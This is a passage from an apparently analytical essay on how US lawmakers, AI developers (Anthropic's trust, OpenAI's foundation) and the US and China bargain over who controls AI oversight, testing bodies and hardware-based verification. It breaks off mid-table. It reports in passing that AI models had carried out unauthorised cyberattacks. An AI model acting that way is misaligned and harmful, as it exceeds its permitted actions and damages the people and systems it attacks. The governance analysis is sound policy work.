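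An independent agency would appeal to a party that distrusts the president, so these proposals could be an attempt to gain control. But their sponsors would also pause the most advanced AI work, whoever ran the agency. Republicans who reject the proposals could be objecting to the pause, so their opposition is weak evidence about whether they would accept an independent agency with the milder duties in the FRONTIER Act.

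Other Democrats have proposed giving strong powers to members of Trump's cabinet. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down an AI system after certain catastrophic incidents. Trahan and Klobuchar were willing to negotiate over new powers for the Commerce Secretary. All three did this while Trump was president, which makes it hard to believe that their party will only support a body it expects to control.

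The most open fight over control has been about committees in Congress, mostly among Democrats. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI to combine work now spread across the Senate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, while Cruz said taking AI away from his and other committees made no sense.

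The same problem arose in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had declined to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee. These chairs belong to the same party, which will hold the majority, but they are still competing for control. This suggests that the important rivalries over AI oversight are sometimes within a party.

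In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, proposes starting with a temporary commission. Congressional leaders, former officials, developers and independent experts would spend six months working out what the government's role should be. An advisory commission would be less threatening to committee chairs, but they would still have to pass whatever it recommended.

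### A testing centre with three names

The federal government already has a centre that tests advanced AI models. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. WilmerHale reports that by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

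The names suggest a change of priorities, but they don't show whether the testing has become better or worse. WilmerHale expects Democrats to investigate this question in 2027, including how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The centre also has no power to stop a release. Baird points out that its parent institute develops standards by consensus and is not a regulator.

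The executive branch could easily change the centre because it had created the centre itself, as Howell and Lewis would predict. Obernolte and Trahan tried to give it a firmer basis in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the draft would have put the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. A later president could not have abolished the centre without Congress, but could still have replaced its leaders, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

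Obernolte's support for this plan is some evidence against control-seeking, because his party already controlled the centre and had no immediate need to protect it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Republicans might have expected to lose the presidency in 2028, and a centre that issues voluntary guidelines would harm them less under a rival's control than one that could block models.

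### What is blocking a law?

If the parties mainly wanted control, we would expect them to broadly agree on what to check but argue over appointments, removal and votes. We would expect different disputes under the other explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control-seeking | Each party refuses to give powers to the other's appointees. | Several Democrats offered powers to Trump's cabinet. The open fights over control were about committees. |
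| Preemption of state law | Talks stall over whether states can keep their own rules, and each party divides. | This was the most opposed part of the House plan, and Trahan's rewrite would weaken it. |
| Filibuster | A bill wins a majority in the Senate but not 60 votes. | Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill had reached a Senate vote. |
| Veto | Republicans hold back because the president opposes a bill. | Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules, but some Republicans kept negotiating. |
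| Industry lobbying | Bills change or stop after developers object. | One report said that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate deal on hold. |
| Disagreement about risk | Proposals range widely, even within a party. | Democrats proposed everything from safety reports to a ban on superintelligence. |

The best evidence is for preemption, meaning that a federal law overrides state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, calls it the most opposed provision in the House package. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, the June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models. Unions and advocacy groups objected. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft could not be a basis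 for productive talks.

Preemption is partly about control too. After the election Democrats will hold 30 governorships, so overriding state laws would move authority from many Democratic state governments to a Republican administration. Control is not the whole reason for the dispute, though, because some Republicans evidently wanted to protect state laws even with their own party in charge in Washington. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes how the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators were less united than the vote suggests, since it came after a compromise had collapsed and even Cruz, who had negotiated the ban, voted to remove it. But the compromise collapsed because a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, withdrew her support.

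The filibuster cannot directly explain why the FRONTIER Act had not reached the House floor, because the House has no filibuster. Saxena found that 11 related bills had cleared a House committee in July and none had gone further by mid-September. The original package covered so many subjects that its authors had split it up to suit the committees involved. Obernolte called the process frustratingly slow. Congressional leaders may also avoid spending time on a bill they expect to fail in the Senate, so the filibuster could still have an effect without anyone using it.

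The veto probably has a larger effect of this kind. On 14 September Trump said that the government already had adequate powers over AI companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked his opposition to the lack of consensus. Despite the likely veto, Cruz kept looking for a deal, and his fellow Republican Senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A president may also oppose an oversight body because he dislikes regulation, even if he would appoint everyone who ran it. Trump's resistance to a law that would strengthen his own Commerce Secretary is hard to explain as an attempt to gain control.

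There is much less public evidence about lobbying. In October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed the Senate agreement. The report rests on unnamed sources and doesn't establish what Anthropic objected to, so the company may have wanted stricter rules or weaker ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers, like safety advocates, supported disclosure and outside audits.

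Disagreement about risk explains why Democrats and Republicans have not agreed on a bill, even though many in both parties want more regulation. Hendrix cites a survey in which 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people who want more regulation can disagree about whether to require safety reports, block particular models or ban superintelligence. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which of the main ideas could become law.

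The evidence suggests that competition between the parties for control has not been the main obstacle to an AI oversight law. Preemption, disagreement about how much to regulate, and Trump's opposition have been bigger obstacles. But the negotiations may not have reached the stage at which control becomes the hardest issue. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were also unusually willing to work across party lines from the start, and party leaders may care more than they do about who appoints the Under Secretary.

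Congress could test this in 2027 by requiring the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary. The Democratic majority could then reject a nominee it distrusted, and a future Republican majority could reject a Democratic president's nominee. If Republicans who support the rest of the bill abandoned it over the confirmation requirement, concern about control would explain the parties' opposition much better than it does now. The same would be true if Democrats won the audits and state powers they wanted but still refused to let Trump's appointees enforce them.

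## How do AI developers bargain over the bodies that oversee them?

Congress has not passed an oversight law, but leading AI developers already answer to bodies that they helped to design. At Anthropic and OpenAI, these bodies are part of the company itself. Founders, investors and state officials bargained over the bodies' powers, and all of them could see that outside money would shift control of the companies.

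### Anthropic's trust

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect and remove the directors, and Anthropic argues that this pushes directors to put financial interests first. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a counterweight. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company control a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number of directors they choose would rise in stages, depending on the date and how much money Anthropic had raised, and would reach a majority within four years.

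Anthropic wanted time to correct an untested design, and it thought a young company works best when it has few people to consult. It also expected its effects on society to grow, so the trust would have the most power when mistakes could do the most harm.

In late 2023 the trust had the right to fill one of Anthropic's five board seats, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from ailabwatch, reports that the company's 2024 charter let the trust fill two seats from July of that year and three from November. The trust used these rights slowly. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but its choice of Jay Kreps became public only in May 2024. The trust later chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which Anthropic announced gave the trust's appointees a majority.

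Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company therefore shaped the trust at the start but gave up its formal say over later appointments. Recent trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

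Anthropic wanted its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be hard to undo, but wasn't confident enough in the design to make it permanent. A large enough majority of stockholders can therefore amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The 2024 charter gave stockholders two ways to change its provisions protecting the trust.

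| Route | Votes needed until November 2025 | Votes needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the earliest investors' shares and of other investors' voting shares | 75 per cent of the founders' shares, 50 per cent of the earliest investors' and 75 per cent of other investors' |
| One vote of all stockholders | 75 per cent | 85 per cent |

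Either route also needed the support of 75 per cent of the directors. On a board of five with three trust appointees, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's appointees.

Outsiders cannot tell how secure Anthropic's trust is, because the charter is only part of the bargain and Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. ailabwatch worries that the agreement lets the company and some large, long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust, which might give them a way to control it. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the charter, as amended in September 2026, that lets stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the agreement.

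### The founders take some control back

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and several of its suppliers were among the buyers. Before the sale, the company created a single Class F share for its seven founders. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and a majority of the seven decides how to cast them (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on these matters, however many shares they buy.

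Anthropic's founders can fill three of the seven board seats, and the trust fills four but fully controls only three of them. Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) explains that the trust needs the consent of a nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove the fourth director. If the company and the trust cannot agree on that director, the safeguards include a vote by employees. If the founders' three directors disagree with the trust's other three, the fourth trust appointee would have the deciding vote, like the chair of a deadlocked inspection council.

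Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, thinks the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering the company's governance. The commentator thezvi goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reading the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Anthropic's founders lose their extra votes once fewer than three of them remain in the entity that holds the Class F share. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so public shareholders would need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, although he thinks its members know more about governance than about AI safety.

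The design protects the company's mission from investors, but it also protects the founders from the trust as long as most of them stay. The founders may have good reasons for this, since they cannot know what future trustees will want, but founders who mainly wanted to keep control would do the same. They strengthened their position just before the sale, when they could still write the terms and new shareholders could only accept them or not buy.

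The trust also has no direct power over Anthropic's models or its chief executive. If it thinks a release is too dangerous, it has to persuade the directors or replace them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Infobae, doubts that it could always get a majority. The trust's appointees may have money at stake, though the trustees do not. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix whom the trust put on the board, has Anthropic stock, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*).

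### OpenAI's nonprofit

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which a nonprofit then fully controlled, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not run the company without its money and employees. Anthropic's suppliers could have similar influence without votes. Google, for example, holds mostly non-voting shares, but Zinner reports that Anthropic can ask it for another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions.

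In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a separate company that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. But it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After both attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

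Under the October 2025 terms, only the Foundation can appoint the business's directors, and the business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or give other stockholders a vote in electing directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may attend every meeting of the business's board but cannot be a member of it. The committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, whereas Anthropic's trust has no direct veto over releases.

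The attorneys general secured rules for changing these arrangements, evidently because they expected pressure on them. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

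The Foundation's board could still undo much of this, because the memorandum lets it decide whether to give up the special stock on which the Foundation's control depends. The notice period gives California time to bargain or go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto. Both states elect their attorneys general, so officials who had no part in the deal may decide how firmly to enforce it.

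Investors also have some power over OpenAI's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of critics, explains that two-thirds of the business's shareholders can remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a nine-member board, they could remove three directors a year. The Foundation, not the investors, would choose the replacements, but a director who wanted to stay might still hesitate to delay a profitable model.

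The coalition is more worried about who sits on the two boards. At first all but one of the Foundation's directors also served on the business's board, and a year later the agreement would require only two who did not. The same people would be overseeing themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The Foundation also had a reason to favour speed, because it owned about a quarter of the business and would receive more shares if their value rose tenfold within fifteen years.

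Even so, the coalition judged the result much better than OpenAI's first plan. The attorneys general got these terms because they could hold up a deal OpenAI wanted to complete. They lost most of that bargaining power once the deal was complete. They dealt with this commitment problem by putting some of the new rules in the business's charter and others in a contract that OpenAI cannot cancel.

### A standards body for the whole industry

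On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to test advanced models from every leading developer. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

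Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI watchdog, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Most of the board would be independent of the industry. But the industry would provide most of the money, because testing would need top experts and a lot of computing, as Hassabis argued in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

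The White House was soon considering a similar plan. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it and that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The SEC would supervise the new body because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to organisations of this kind. But the president appoints the SEC's commissioners, so an election could change who supervises the testers.

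In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that FINRA could be a reasonable model but think its success will depend on the details. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. They compare a developer-funded testing body to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

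FINRA tries to prevent this by giving its public governors more seats than industry has. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a board can still suffer from "composition drift", in which its public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's attention gradually moves away from the public's priorities. This can happen without any rule change. Suppose a board has seven public members and six from industry. If one public member starts hoping for a job at a developer, industry could win votes seven to six even though public members still officially hold the majority.

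A third worry is that developers control access to their models. They currently decide what evaluators may see of each release, and they require evaluators to sign confidentiality agreements. An independent board would be of little use if a developer could refuse to hand over its next model.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work so that no single source of money could influence all of it. People paid entirely from outside the industry would define what counts as safe. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers would make evaluators less dependent on developers for their next job. Allied governments and public-interest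 groups would have reserved seats.

These remedies address the right problems, but some of them only shift the contest for control to another place. If the neutral money comes from Congress, the party that controls the budget can cut it. Public-interest institutions can also have ties to developers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the research organisation RAND as a possible tester, and Jason Matheny was running RAND when Anthropic chose him as one of its first trustees. Combining money with access seems the most useful idea, because a developer that broke such an agreement would have to break it openly.

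A design published in Lawfare is meant more to limit presidents' influence over the oversight board than to limit developers'. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Developers would elect the industry's representatives. Because nobody outside the board could remove a member who came to favour the industry, the first appointments would matter a great deal.

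### Checkers that developers invite in

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company might notice a danger months before release, but the company controls their access to its buildings and computers. If it also chooses and pays them, they could lose the next contract for writing a critical report. The matching pledge helps a little, because a company that expelled its evaluators would look worse if its rival had kept them.

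Anthropic was willing to embed evaluators on its own, but thezvi reads its filing as ruling out slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too. This distinction is reasonable for a company in a race, because a developer that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time, while one that slows down alone could lose its position.

Later that month the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself (Associated Press). An external auditor is a stronger check than an internal one, whose boss can reassign her, but a developer that hires its own external auditor can replace that auditor the next year. The accord would restrain developers more if someone else appointed the auditors, or if a developer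 had to explain publicly why it had dismissed one.

A law can make outside checks harder to cancel. California has new laws on private verifiers and auditors, but legally requiring developers to use a verifier does not ensure that the verifier is strict. If developers can choose their verifier, they may look for the most lenient, and verifiers may relax their standards to win customers. A state can prevent this by assigning verifiers or by revoking the licences of careless ones. Congress could override California's laws, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act intended.

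### Insurance or influence?

Developers might accept oversight early so that tests are already in place if a less careful rival overtakes them. Or they might support it early because they can still influence who runs it and what it checks.

Suppose a developer would lose 2 a year from independent tests while it leads, because they delay its releases, but would gain 3 a year from them if it fell behind, because they would delay the new leader. It should support the tests if it thinks its chance of being behind is above 40 per cent (2 ÷ 5). If it can shape the tests so that it loses only 0.5 while it leads, it should support them if that chance is above about 14 per cent (0.5 ÷ 3.5). A developer that is fairly confident of staying ahead will therefore support only a body it can shape, while one that expects to be overtaken will also accept an independent body.

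The public record doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Hassabis's plan would start with voluntary tests and rely on industry funding, which suits developers that want influence. But he also proposed that the board have an independent majority and that passing the tests later become compulsory. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both praised the plan. They could do so without committing to anything or saying which version they would accept.

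Anthropic's pledge in September fits the insurance explanation quite well, because thezvi thinks the company was struggling against OpenAI and others. But OpenAI, which was doing better, quickly matched the pledge. AI models had also recently carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so both companies had reason to fear an accident or harsher laws. They may simply have wanted every developer to bear the same costs, since a company that is careful alone can lose customers to one that isn't. OpenAI's restructuring fits neither explanation, because the company first proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight and kept it after two state officials intervened.

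A better test would be to offer developers a body they could not shape, one with guaranteed access to unreleased models and safety standards written without industry funding. Developers that want insurance should still support it, especially if they are losing ground, while those that want influence should start to object or ask for the voluntary version back. The new Congress may provide such a test in 2027 if it writes rules that give developers less say than the White House's plan would have.

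Arguments over the industry's own seats would also be evidence of what developers expect, because a leading developer that fears decline should prefer equal votes to votes weighted by revenue or computing power.

Private records would be the best evidence, as they were for arms inspections. Board minutes could show whether executives discussed what would happen if a rival took the lead, or how to get friendly people onto a new oversight board. Investor documents are weaker evidence, although companies can be sued for misleading statements in them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Investors can learn from this that the company may restrain itself, but not whether it would let somebody else decide when it should.

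## Could the United States and China agree on a verification body while the AI lead may change?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has offered to let the other inspect its data centres. A verification body for the two countries exists only in researchers' proposals, which differ a good deal in how they would treat a country that loses its lead.

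### What the two governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed to a version of the proposal in Washington a few days later. Their governments would set up a channel for reporting incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

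The published terms leave out most of what would matter for control. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. Until the governments define the word, each can decide what to report. The channel was probably easy to agree on because neither government gives up any control. But it could also be unreliable, because a government will be least willing to report an incident that reveals how capable its models are.

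War on the Rocks describes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no way to verify or enforce anything.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced two more promises. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. On 20 November Trump, who had opposed global AI rules the day before, announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers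 few results* (2026). In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has met. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to compare their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Comparing practices would help a future verification body, whose members would need to agree on tests, but it is much less intrusive than letting a rival test one's own models.

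The understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi they would "never have a problem" as long as both were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Harack and colleagues' estimate implies that the tools for checking data centres will not be ready by then.

### Who says they are ahead?

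American officials say the United States is ahead in AI. Trump has mentioned estimates of a lead of up to two years, according to CBS News, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. But Trump also worries about losing the lead. He said in November that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position", according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

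Xi has been more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he describes both countries as major AI powers that compete but have even more reason to cooperate. He wants them to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. This may be sincere, but a country that is behind also has an interest in saying it, because it would learn more from openness than the country ahead would.

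Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), believes Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Both could be right, because the country in the lead loses little by talking. If the talks turned to inspections, confidence in its lead could make the United States demand more than an equal share of control, as the likely winner does in Forethought's model.

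The United States is also trying to influence who leads. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A treaty that froze each country's number of chips at current levels would preserve an American advantage that China is working to remove. But if China made ending the restrictions a condition of accepting inspections, it would be asking the United States to speed up the shift that the United States fears.

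### Which checks need a shared body?

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. One relies on security features built into chips, and two rely on separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A country could do some of this verification alone and continue after losing the lead.

| Check | Could a country do it alone? | What it would need from others |
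|---|---|---|
| Watching sites by satellite and estimating their electricity use | Yes | Nothing |
| Tracing chip sales | Partly | Records from manufacturers and customs offices |
| Hearing from whistleblowers | Yes, if they can reach it safely | A promise from their own government not to punish them |
| Interviewing engineers | No | The host's permission |
| Attaching monitoring devices to chips | No | Entry to the site and a device both sides trust |
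| Reading security features built into chips | No | A chip design both sides trust, and access to its reports |

Countries can do more on their own to find a secret data centre than to check what a declared one is doing. A shared verification body matters most for declared sites, where inspectors need the host's cooperation and both sides need to trust the equipment.

Even then, the two countries could avoid a council. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, each could send its own inspectors to the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Neither needed a vote to do so, so a country would have kept its inspections even if it lost influence. A similar quota for data centres would avoid arguments over the chair and the voting threshold. But it would not reassure other countries, and each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. It would also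 depend on both sides continuing to cooperate, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

### Seats in Shanghai and at the United Nations

A larger organisation could supply neutral inspectors, but the two governments already disagree about where AI diplomacy should take place. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai, and left the details for later discussion. A host country decides who gets a visa and can more easily place its own people on the staff, though it doesn't automatically control the organisation. An American AI plan published the same week called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, so the United States was unlikely to accept Chinese or China-based inspectors from such an organisation.

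The United Nations has a panel of forty scientists who will assess research on AI. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from any country, so the United States and China face the same limit as countries with no AI industry. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. American diplomats objected to the UN having such a role, so more American seats would probably not have changed their vote. Their opposition is a bad sign for any UN body with the power to inspect, since this panel only reports on evidence.

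### A council with two vetoes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid this problem by putting the United States and China in charge from the start. Both would sit on an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries with significant power or influence over AI development. A technical body would make decisions about verification, and any Council member could veto them.

If the veto covers inspections, China and the United States could each block inspections of their own data centres. The technical body's inspections would go ahead by default, as under a red-light rule, but the accused country's vote alone would be enough to stop one. Countries outside the Council, such as France and India, would have no veto, so the treaty would bind them much more tightly than its two founders.

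The veto would make the treaty easier for the United States and China to sign, since neither could be outvoted. Each would also keep its veto if the AI lead changed, whereas votes based on computing power could shift. But either country could block inspections of itself, so neither could count on inspecting the other.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by supporting independent verification by each country. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could still use satellites, informants and records of chip sales, and might treat the veto itself as evidence. The draft also allows sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden AI project, so a veto would block the inspection without settling the dispute. A country that had fallen behind would then have to either leave its suspicion unresolved or confront a stronger rival without proof.

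The limits on training could cause a dispute even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues expect that improved methods will let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, about twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. To prevent this, the draft restricts research into better methods. If the restrictions worked badly, the Council would have to lower the limit, and a founder that benefited from the old limit could refuse.

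On the other hand, a halt would slow changes in the lead. If neither country may train larger models, the one behind cannot use them to overtake the other, so a shift large enough to meet Powell's condition for a breakdown is less likely. A country that built more chip factories during the halt could still improve its position for when training resumed.

A founder could also leave. An earlier version of the draft, which MIRI published online in 2025, required a year's notice. During that year, the country would have to help inspectors make sure it couldn't build dangerous AI after leaving. A country leaving in order to build such AI would be unlikely to cooperate, but its refusal would give the others some warning.

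### Chips that enforce the rules

Chips could also do much of the checking, leaving a council fewer decisions to fight over. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that can read everything going in or out. This processor could certify that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or any other details. It could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping a training run at the limit. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports and could also permanently disable the chip.

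Control would then depend on who can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues say that power could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If both the United States and China had to approve every change, neither could loosen the limit alone after an election or overtaking the other. A country that fell behind would keep receiving reports from its rival's chips, because nobody would need to vote on them.

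However, requiring joint approval could give each country a powerful new control right. The chips might have to install a software update every three months or stop working. If both countries had to sign each update, either could shut down every chip in the system by refusing. If China later had more chips than the United States, for example, a shutdown would hurt China more. The threat of a shutdown might deter China from cheating, but the United States could also use it to extract unrelated concessions.

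The two countries could avoid this by keeping the old rules in force whenever they fail to agree on new ones. Petrie and colleagues also discuss guaranteeing that nobody could later block certain uses. Hospitals and banks could then keep running existing models during a dispute over training. But both protections would weaken the threat that might deter the stronger country from cheating.

A country that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing new ones without the second processor. If its stock of chips doubles every year and it starts making unrestricted chips today, it will have as many unrestricted chips as restricted ones after one year, and three times as many after two. The rules on its old chips would therefore slow it down only briefly.

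A country without advanced chip factories couldn't switch to making its own unrestricted chips, which currently favours the United States and its partners. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, it will also be able to leave an agreement it signed while it depended on foreign chips. This commitment problem exists even if the lead in AI models never changes. The parties could reduce it by monitoring chip factories, which are few and hard to hide, so that they would notice if a country switched to unrestricted chips.

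China would also have reasons to distrust the hardware. Petrie and colleagues expect American export controls to drive some of its early development, and Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in one of its chips. The proposed remedy is a design that anyone can examine. But a particular chip might not match the design, so both countries would have to watch the chips being made. Early versions may also have to compromise on security, and a weakness that only one country knew about would be worse than no device, because the other country would trust false reports.

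### Three years later

Suppose country A leads in AI when it founds a verification body with country B, and B overtakes A three years later. A then suspects a banned training run at one of B's data centres and asks for an inspection, but B objects. The body's council has five votes, one each for A and B and three for other countries.

Those three may hesitate to offend whichever country has the best models. Suppose each of them has a 50 per cent chance of supporting a request from the leading country and a 20 per cent chance of opposing it, and otherwise abstains. For a request from the country behind, the chance of support is 30 per cent and the chance of opposition is 40 per cent.

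| Rule | What A needs | Chance of an inspection when A led | Chance after A falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
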